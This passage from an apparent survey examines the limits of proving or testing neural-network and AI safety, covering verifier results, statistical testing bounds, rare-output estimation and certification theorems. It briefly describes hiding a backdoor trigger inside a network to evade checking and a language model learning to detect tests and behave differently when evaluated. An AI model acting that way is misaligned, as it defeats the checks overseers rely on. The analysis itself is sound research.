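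Bergsträßer and colleagues study *unique-hard attention*, a simplified form of attention in which each position takes information only from the highest-scoring position. They prove that the question is then *EXPSPACE-complete*, which means it is decidable, but the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer.

The proof relies on counting. A small transformer can check that a text lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on in order by comparing each number with the one before it. If it accepts only complete lists, the shortest text it accepts is exponentially long. A more elaborate version, which checks a grid of symbols row by row, raises this length to at least 2^(2ⁿ) for a transformer of size polynomial in n. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ tokens. Such a transformer could behave well on every text anyone will ever write and still be unsafe by this definition.

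Small design choices affect how hard the network is to check. When each position attends only to earlier ones, the problem is still EXPSPACE-hard if ties go to the most recent position, but it is in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, if ties go to the earliest.

Real transformers use *softmax* attention, which spreads the weight over all positions. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that the question is undecidable for softmax transformers with only two attention layers, even if the transformers have no information about word order. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, for which no algorithm can determine whether every given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

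A transformer can test a proposed solution to a polynomial equation by counting letters. For the equation x² − 2y² = 1, the text contains x copies of "a" and y copies of "b", so "aaabb" represents x = 3 and y = 2. With an end marker, this text has six positions. The network attends equally to all of them to compute the proportion of a's, 3/6. It then keeps this number at the three "a" positions, replaces it with zero elsewhere, and averages again, which gives (3 × 3/6)/6 = 9/36. The same steps give 4/36 for the b's and 1/36 for the end marker. Since 9/36 − 2 × 4/36 − 1/36 = 0, the transformer accepts the text. For any polynomial equation, researchers can build a transformer that accepts at least one text exactly when the equation has a solution. Two layers are enough because every such equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic equations.

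These fractions need more digits as the text grows, so the theorem requires precision that is finite for each text but has no upper limit. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves undecidability for another class of transformers, whose precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

Fixed precision removes much of this power. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) models it by keeping q decimal places and discarding the rest. With three decimal places, equal attention over 1,001 tokens gives each a weight of 0.000, and the transformer can no longer count them.

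### Transformers that write before answering

Language models write intermediate text, called *chain of thought*, and read it back. This text can serve as memory, as the tape does for a Turing machine. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with chain of thought can carry out any computation any program can. The proof assumes that the model can write an unlimited amount of text, that its attention scores increase with the logarithm of the text's length, and that some neurons switch abruptly from 0 to 1. For arbitrary input texts, it also assumes that the model is given information about the relative positions of tokens. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every such model whether it will ever write a particular forbidden token.

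In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) work under more realistic conditions, rounding the numbers inside the model and choosing a time limit T in advance. The depth and width of their transformers need to grow only with the logarithm of T. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Safety is decidable for each of these transformers because of the time limit. But T can be exponential in the size of the transformer, so Pérez-Acle's argument about time budgets implies that checking some of them takes exponentially long.

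| Type of network | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, ReLU | Does any input in a given set produce a forbidden output? | NP-complete |
| Feed-forward, sigmoid or tanh | The same | Decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer |
| Feed-forward, quantised | The same | Decidable, NP-hard |
| Recurrent, unlimited precision | Does any sequence lead to a forbidden output? | Undecidable |
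| Recurrent, D numbers of k bits | The same | Decidable, with up to 2^(kD) states |
| Transformer, unique-hard attention | Does any text, of any length, produce a forbidden output? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer, softmax, precision without an upper limit | The same | Undecidable, even with two attention layers |
| Transformer, softmax, unlimited chain of thought | Does the model ever write a forbidden token? | Undecidable, under the assumptions of Jiang and colleagues |

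### What current tools can solve

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Each benchmark was worth up to 100 points, and α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions and scored 2,279 points. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. PyRAT came third with 1,814 points.

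Checking the aircraft networks once took up to several days but is now routine. All three of these tools completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The specification held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits a problem into cases, and it proved only 54 of those 139 specifications. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

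The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, which allowed changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. Two image transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters were much harder. With 100 seconds per specification, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200, each allowing every pixel to change by up to 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most specifications with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof.

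The language benchmark covers narrow tasks, such as recognising that a user is asking if the system is a robot. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools check only a small classifier that reads 30 numbers, not the language model itself. Even for this classifier, 662 of the 1,080 specifications were false.

### Hard in the worst case

Checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no checker is fast on all of them unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. This result doesn't show how often training produces networks that are hard to check. Four tools solved all 100 of the competition's 3-SAT networks, which encode puzzles with up to 100 variables. In trained networks, bounds often show immediately that most neurons are always active or always inactive, especially when the inputs can vary only slightly. Only the remaining neurons may need to be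 split into separate cases.

The best evidence on how hard checking usually is comes from Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. With 1,000 seconds allowed for each question, about 5% remained unsolved. The unsolved share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. In one pair, widening the network raised the share from 6.6% to 14.3%, but in another pair it made almost no difference.

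Those classifiers were trained to be robust in a way that tools can prove, which lowers their accuracy. One of them classified 57% of ordinary test images correctly, on a dataset where good conventional networks exceed 95%. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of the test images that the classifier would remain correct under small changes to the image.

The competition's overall success rate is not a reliable estimate for networks in general either. Some benchmark designers removed the questions that simple bound propagation could answer, so the remaining questions are harder than those in everyday use. But the participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and many adjusted their tools to suit those benchmarks.

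Typical results are least informative when the supplier of a network wants to prevent inspection. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but leaves more neurons uncertain. The two best tools still solved all 120 questions in the benchmark built with it, while another tool, n2v, solved only 33. A supplier could instead embed a 3-SAT puzzle too hard for any existing tool, so that the network misbehaves only on an input that encodes the solution.

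## What can testing establish?

If a network is too hard to verify, or nobody can describe its environment exactly, engineers can still test it. Even if they see no failures, they can calculate an upper limit on how often it fails.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an engineer tests the cart 1,000 times and it never crashes. For each run, the engineer picks the starting distance and the obstacle's movement at random from the conditions the cart will meet in use. Let p be the probability that a run picked this way ends in a crash. The cart's behavior is not random, so p is the share of runs in real use whose conditions lead to a crash.

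One run passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be about 1 in 23,000, which makes 1% hard to believe. If p were 0.1%, the chance would be 37%, so the clean record is no reason to reject that figure. A common convention, 95% confidence, is to reject any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The remaining values satisfy

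(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives −n ln(1 − p) ≤ 3.0, after rounding. Since p ≤ −ln(1 − p), p is at most about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the cart's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

The 95% describes the method's reliability, not the probability that p is below 0.3%. An engineer who uses the method on many systems will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

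| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time for one cart, at ten seconds a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 2,995 | 8.3 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 347 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 950 years |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more runs. A single crash among the 1,000 runs would raise the 95% upper limit on the crash rate from 0.3% to 0.47%.

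A clean test record is weak evidence of safety over much longer periods of use. If a cart crashed on 0.3% of its runs, there would be a 95% chance of at least one crash in the next 1,000.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require far greater reliability than a thousand clean runs can show. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this is reasonable: at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

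In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software. If its probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, the average wait for one failure is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

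Engineers normally fix faults as tests reveal them. *Reliability growth models* use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program is after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from six programs. For one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the aviation target requires a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet that target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the most favourable of the six programs, the prediction was 45,000 years.

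Testing can work if a system receives inputs rarely and each input can be tested quickly. By the same calculation, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. This doesn't work for flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. Cheap computing has since weakened the objection to testing for systems that run in a simulator, because a million simulated copies would cut 1.14 million years of testing to about 14 months. The result would then depend on how closely the simulator matches reality.

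Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. They show that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. This person would have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more. Someone who can watch for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds of a million more, essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before testing begins.

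Evidence other than testing could support the belief that a system is reliable, but Littlewood and Strigini found the usual sources weak. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next system will fall short is still 1 in 12. Running several separately written programs and taking a vote helps less than it seems to. Three programs that each fail once in a thousand inputs would all fail together once in a billion if their failures were independent, but an input that makes one program fail is often hard for the others too. Networks trained on the same data have even more in common than separately written programs do.

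None of this rules out extremely reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew how reliable the switches were because many copies had been in use, but someone deciding whether to put a new system into service has no such evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

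### How many miles are enough?

The target for cars is less demanding than for airliners, because human drivers crash far more often. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat the American rates for 2013. The first row below applies the zero-failure bound to miles instead of runs. All the figures use 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

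| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for humans, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Show that the rate is 20% better than for humans | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to reach 275 million miles, and about 500 years to reach 11 billion.

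The Google project later became the taxi company Waymo. Figures that Waymo announced in September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human through the end of June. They imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent. Waymo adjusted the human rates for where its cars drive and raised the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes.

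The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for humans, though Waymo had driven relatively little there. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

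This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile. It helps that a reduction of 80% takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20% that Kalra and Paddock assumed. But at the national rate in the table, 271.3 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles required. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

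Kalra and Paddock were also right that this kind of evidence would not be available before release. Waymo collected the miles by running a taxi service. It bases its decisions to release new software on a separate *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and later checks those decisions against the crash figures.

### When the calculation does not apply

The limit of 3/n depends on several assumptions, and learned systems can break all of them.

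Tests must be drawn from the conditions in which the system will be used. The cart passed every ten-second test when it started at least 10 metres from the creeping obstacle, but it would crash in the sixth second if it started 1 metre away. If 5% of real runs start at 1 metre, at least 5% of all real runs will end in a crash, whatever limit on the crash rate the engineer calculated from the longer distances. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get no appreciable snow, so we cannot tell from the 271.3 million miles how its cars handle a snowstorm.

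Tests must also be independent. Running the cart 1,000 times from the same distance against the same obstacle amounts to one test, and passing one test rules out only failure rates above 95%. Test sets for language models can have a milder version of this problem. If 1,000 prompts are close variations on ten ideas, and the model treats all the variations of an idea alike, passing all 1,000 rules out only failure rates above 26%, instead of those above 0.3%.

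The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, which is rarely true of software in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair could make a program less reliable by any amount, so testing alone can give confidence in a repair only if the new version is run for a long time. The problem is worse for a neural network because retraining can change all its weights at once, including those behind behaviour that was fine before. Strictly, each new version resets the count of clean runs to zero. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, partly because splitting them up would leave too few for each comparison. The combined miles are a sensible basis for measuring the effect of the whole service, but they give no limit for the latest version.

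Developers can also invalidate a test by using it to choose or improve the system. Suppose a team trains 300 networks, each of which fails on 0.5% of inputs, and runs them all through the same 1,000 tests. Any one network has only a 0.7% chance of passing every test. But if the networks fail on unrelated inputs, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes, and the team would then report that its failure rate is at most 0.3%, when it is actually 0.5%. The team can correct for this by dividing the 5% chance of error it accepts by the number of networks, which raises the limit to 0.87%. No such correction is available if the team trains a network on the test questions, since the network could memorise the answers. The team then needs new tests.

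Finally, the system must behave the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was under way. Programmers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behaviour during training, because test prompts often differ from real requests in wording or plausibility. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this behaviour.

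### Failures too rare to observe

A language model may answer billions of requests, so developers care about failures far too rare to appear in a test of a few thousand. Several groups have tried to estimate how often such failures occur by collecting more information from each test case than whether the model passed.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance that a request produces an unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, and they study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests.

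Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of e⁻¹⁶, about 1 in 9 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has e⁻⁸, about 1 in 3,000. Multiplying the number of requests by ten halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a probability of e⁻⁴, about 1 in 55, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have e⁻², about 1 in 7. A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but could still forecast trouble at 100,000 from these probabilities. The actual method transforms the ten highest probabilities in the test so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fits a line to them.

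Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models and the base models they were trained from, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. An ordinary pass-or-fail test with 900 clean results would have been compatible with up to 300 failures in 90,000.

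These forecasts are useful warnings, but they lack the guarantee that the zero-failure bound provides. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by at least that much. The method also assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that test and real requests come from the same distribution. The experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

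Other researchers estimate the probability of a rare output directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate how often a small transformer will produce a particular token, given an exact description of how inputs arise and a model that always chooses the highest-scoring token. Their most successful approach was *importance sampling*, which oversamples inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. For example, suppose the cart starts within 1 metre of the obstacle once in a million runs, and always crashes when it does. A tester could start half the runs that close and count each crash as two millionths of a crash. A few dozen runs would then give an estimate close to the true rate of one in a million.

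The tester has to know where to look. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it returned an estimate of zero, which looks like perfect safety. The main alternative works with the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines them, so that 1,000 recorded activations yield a million artificial ones. This avoids most zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts as independent when they often are not.

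Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes the first of nine thresholds, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, the probability of passing all nine is 10⁻⁹. At each stage the program discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest, and makes small random changes to the copies while keeping them plausible. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the recombining method on one-layer and four-layer transformers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombining method could do better because its errors are usually overestimates, so someone looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

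The new method's estimate is also only as good as its fitted approximation of which activations are plausible. In these experiments, the rare event was a single token from a small model, which is much easier to define than a harmful answer from a large one.

Developers who want a guarantee can use a *distributional certificate*, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate for one precisely described source of inputs. For example, if a program generates prompts at random from a fixed set of templates, and a language model answers all 3,000 prompts in a random sample acceptably, then with 95% confidence it fails on at most 0.1% of the prompts the program can generate, weighted by how often each one comes up. This holds however many prompts are possible, and it does not require inspecting the model's weights. But the certificate relies on the zero-failure bound, so a limit of one in a billion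 still takes 3 billion prompts, and the guarantee does not cover user inputs that the templates leave out.

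## What happens when undecidability and statistical uncertainty meet?

Testing is an incomplete substitute for proof where no algorithm can decide whether a system is safe, because the undecidable questions are mostly about unlimited time and every test stops. An engineer can restrict the claim to a fixed period, which usually makes the question decidable, but testing still cannot show that the probability of failure is zero.

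Testing is especially uninformative when the obstacle carries a computer that runs some program P. That environment is deterministic, so an uneventful test of N seconds shows only that P does not stop within N steps, however often the engineer repeats it. The engineer can learn more from testing when the obstacle is random, because there is then a probability to estimate.

### An obstacle that almost never moves

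Suppose the obstacle is initially stationary and has a probability p of starting to approach in each second. Once it starts, it moves at 0.5 metres per second, and the cart crashes within five seconds.

Let p be one in a million. An engineer tests the cart for 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours. The chance that the obstacle starts moving during the test is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%,

so nine times out of ten the engineer sees nothing wrong. Customers then use the cart for 10 million seconds, about 116 days. The chance that the obstacle starts moving in that time is 99.995%.

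Over unlimited time, the probability of a crash is 1 if the per-second crash probability p is positive, and 0 if p is zero. This jump makes the lifetime crash probability impossible to estimate from tests alone. Suppose a tester must watch for N seconds and then estimate the lifetime probability to within 0.4, with 95% confidence. If p is zero, the tester sees no crashes and must usually answer 0.4 or less. But if p is positive and much smaller than 1/N, the tester almost always sees no crashes either, and so usually gives the same answer even though the correct one is 1. A longer test has the same problem at smaller values of p.

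A fixed horizon makes an estimate possible. After 100,000 quiet seconds, the zero-failure bound says with 95% confidence that p is at most 3 in 100,000. The engineer can turn this into a limit for any further period of use:

| Further use | Upper limit on the chance that the obstacle starts moving |
|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 3% |
| 10,000 seconds | 26% |
| 100,000 seconds | 95% |
| 10 million seconds | Almost 100% |

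The limit is informative only when the horizon is much shorter than the test, and it never reaches zero. To lower the limit for 10 million seconds to 1%, the engineer would need 3 billion quiet seconds, or about 95 years with a single cart.

### What a tester has to know in advance

*Statistical model checking* samples a system's runs to estimate how likely it is to satisfy a property. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares the prior knowledge that different methods require about a *Markov chain*, a system with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. A tester can give statistical guarantees for properties over a fixed number of steps without knowing anything about the chain in advance, but for properties over unlimited time, every method compared needs some prior knowledge, such as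 a full map of the possible transitions.

Daca and colleagues give the example of a run that moves back and forth between two states, t and u. The run may have no way out, or there may be a rare exit from u to a third state, r. If the exit exists, the run will eventually take it, however unlikely that is at each visit. In their example, adding this exit raises the probability of ever reaching r from 0.5 to 1. If r is a crash, the tester's verdict depends on whether the exit exists, even though no test may ever have taken it.

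Their own method needs only one number, a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. The algorithm tracks the set of states a run keeps returning to, and stops the run once it has visited each of them often enough. If the set has an exit, the chance of missing it on k visits to the state it leaves from is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. With p_min = 0.01, 500 visits to each state reduce this bound to 0.7%. Each time the run moves on to a different set, the algorithm requires more visits to each state, which keeps the total chance of error under control.

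For the obstacle, this allows a finite test to support a claim about unlimited time. Suppose the engineer knows that p is either zero or at least one in a million. After 3 million seconds without movement, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the obstacle will never move, and the invariant d > 0 then shows that the cart will never crash. This conclusion depends on the assumed minimum. If p is actually one in a billion, there is a 99.7% chance that the obstacle will stay still throughout the test and the engineer will wrongly conclude that it will never move.

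Daca and colleagues call p_min a light assumption in many realistic cases, such as chemical reactions, whose rates usually have known bounds, and models written in a language that states the probabilities. It is a much stronger assumption for a street or the users of a chatbot, because nobody has a list of everything that can happen, let alone a minimum probability for each event. The method also requires the tester to recognise when the system has returned to an earlier state, which is difficult if part of the state is hidden.

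### Learning to be safe

So far we have assumed that the controller does not change. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns how to act by trial and error, and we might hope that it could learn to avoid rare dangers.

Suppose the cart can choose between two lanes, each with an obstacle. In one world, the left obstacle never moves and the right one starts moving with probability p each second. In the other world, the obstacles are swapped. A cart that always chooses the left lane is safe forever in the first world and certain to crash in the second. Until an obstacle moves, the learner has no evidence about which world it is in, so any rule for choosing a lane will pick the wrong one at least half the time in one of the worlds.

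In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur and colleagues (2021) use a pair of environments like this to prove that no learning algorithm can give a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee for every safety specification. Under such a guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the specification is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials needed may depend on δ, ε and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

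In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) identified which goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", have a PAC guarantee. A goal has one if and only if some fixed number of steps is enough to tell whether any given run satisfies it. A guarantee is therefore possible for "the pole stays up for 100 steps" but not for "the pole always stays up".

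Their lower bound follows from the argument about the lanes. The chance that N trials reveal nothing is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the learner is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. To keep the total chance of error below δ, it therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For δ = 5% and p = one in a million, that is 2.3 million. As p approaches zero, the requirement grows without limit, so no number of trials is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms in a small environment with two choices, varying p from 0.1 to 0.001. The algorithms needed more and more trials to find a good policy reliably as p fell.

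Many learning algorithms avoid the problem by *discounting*, which gives later events less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, an event counts for 1% less with each step of delay. If p is one in a million, the certain crash in the dangerous lane has a total weight of only about 1 in 10,000, so the two lanes look almost equally good. Alur and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated probabilities make little difference to discounted goals but can turn the best policy for a safety goal into the worst. A designer can bring the discounted goal closer to the real one by raising the factor towards 1, but how close to 1 the factor must be depends on the unknown probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a family of such methods as using proxies, which match the real goal only in a limit that no actual setting reaches.

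It can even be undecidable whether a finite sample is enough. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) uses a program M to construct a class of functions that assign 0 or 1 to each whole number. In essence, these functions can take any values up to the step at which M stops, and are zero after that. If M stops at step t, a learner has only about t values to find out, so a large enough sample will do. If M never stops, the values at the sampled numbers reveal nothing about the rest. The class is therefore PAC-learnable exactly when M stops, and no algorithm can decide for every such class whether it is learnable. Running M eventually reveals t, and so a sufficient sample size, if M stops, but never gives an answer if it doesn't.

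### Undecidable even with known probabilities

Some questions about a random system are undecidable even when every probability is known exactly. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows this for *partially observable Markov decision processes* (POMDPs) with finitely many states, in which an agent chooses actions without seeing the full state of the system. No algorithm can decide for every such POMDP whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold over unlimited time. Without discounting, no algorithm can even approximate the best achievable probability.

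This matters for certification because an attack can be treated as a plan. Suppose a certifier must show that no input sequence, of any length, makes a random system fail with probability above one half. If the attacker cannot see the system's internal state, finding a sequence that does is the same problem as finding a successful plan, so no certifier can always give the right answer.

The undecidability is surprising for a system with finitely many states, since it cannot store an unlimited amount of information. A proof that Anne Condon and Richard Lipton published in 1989 gets around this with coin tosses. The attacker's inputs spell out a step-by-step record of a program's computation, and the system "fails" if it accepts the record as correct and complete. To check the record, the system has to compare blocks of symbols whose lengths, n and m, can be arbitrarily large. It cannot count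 them, but it can compare two rare events:

- Event A is that 2n coins all land heads, or that 2m coins do. Its probability is about 2^(−2n) + 2^(−2m).
- Event B is that n + m coins all land heads in at least one of two attempts. Its probability is about 2 × 2^(−(n+m)).

The system only has to remember whether each series of tosses has already produced a tail. If n = m, the events are equally likely. If n = 3 and m = 4, A is more likely by about 5 to 4, and with ten times as many coins per symbol the odds become about 512 to 1. The attacker repeats the record until one event has happened without the other on ten occasions, and the system rejects the record if that event was A all ten times. A correct record then passes about 99.9% of the time, and one with a mistake about 2%. A correct record of the program stopping exists only if the program stops, so deciding whether a successful attack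 exists would solve the halting problem. The large gap between 99.9% and 2% also makes approximation impossible.

Small changes to the question make it decidable. If the system receives no inputs from an attacker or planner, solving a set of linear equations gives its probability of ever failing. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) shows that, with a fixed horizon, comparing the outcome with a threshold is decidable but PSPACE-hard. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) uses the known result that an algorithm can decide, in exponential time, whether some strategy keeps a POMDP safe with probability exactly 1. That question is easier because it depends only on which transitions are possible, so an algorithm can track the set of states the system might be in, and n states have only 2ⁿ such sets.

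Hidden information causes the same difficulty in systems with several components. *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* proves that if each component chooses its actions using only local information, no algorithm can compute or approximate the highest probability of reaching a given state.

### A trilemma for certifiers

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines the computational and statistical limits in one theorem: no certifier of alignment can be sound, complete and *tractable* (running in time polynomial in the number of parameters) at once. Alignment here means scoring highly enough on some precisely defined objective that covers all possible inputs.

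Agarwal's *semantic barrier* is the result that no sound and complete certifier can be tractable. It follows from the NP-completeness of checking ReLU networks and, for architectures that can run any program, from Rice's theorem.

The *statistical barrier* is the result that a sound and tractable certifier cannot be complete. A tractable certifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems can give the same outputs on all of them even though only one is aligned. The certifier gives both systems the same verdict. Since it is sound, it must reject both, including the aligned one, so it is not complete.

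Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has a single parameter θ. The system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, meaning θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a certifier that tests no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

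The example exposes a mistake in the argument. Agarwal defines a certifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes that the certifier receives only the system's outputs. A certifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05. This comparison is sound, complete and fast, and it requires no tests.

Even a certifier that sees only outputs can do well here by testing x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is 0.05 or more, so the certifier rejects the system. The only aligned system it rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal derives a much worse limit, in which n tests must miss aligned systems across an interval of at least 1/(2(n + 1)). But Agarwal fixes the tests first and then places the boundary between them, whereas a real certifier knows the specification before choosing its tests.

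Agarwal also argues that the barriers are independent, so the statistical one would remain even if every problem in NP had a fast algorithm. This is false for a certifier that can read the weights, because such algorithms would make checking the usual specifications for ReLU networks fast, sound and complete, even though those specifications cover infinitely many inputs.

If NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, the trilemma still holds for certifiers that can read ReLU networks, though the proof needs only the semantic barrier. For certifiers that see only outputs, the statistical barrier is stronger than Agarwal states. Given any finite set of tests, some ReLU network matches a good network on all of them but violates the specification on another input. A sound certifier that must allow for every ReLU network can therefore never pass any network, even with no time limit, as long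 as it must eventually stop.

### What the 49% experiment measured

To support the trilemma, Agarwal trained a small ReLU network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The specification required an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal then applied the simplest kind of bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network, to ten nested boxes inside that square of inputs. This method proved the specification for boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it showed only that the output is at least 0.0002.

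Completeness concerns only true properties, and the experiment does not establish that the specification was true, so it does not show the loss of completeness that Agarwal describes. The network was right on 95% of a grid of test points. If any of its mistakes were inside the square, the specification was false and no sound certifier could have proved it. Agarwal does not report an exact check of whether the specification held.

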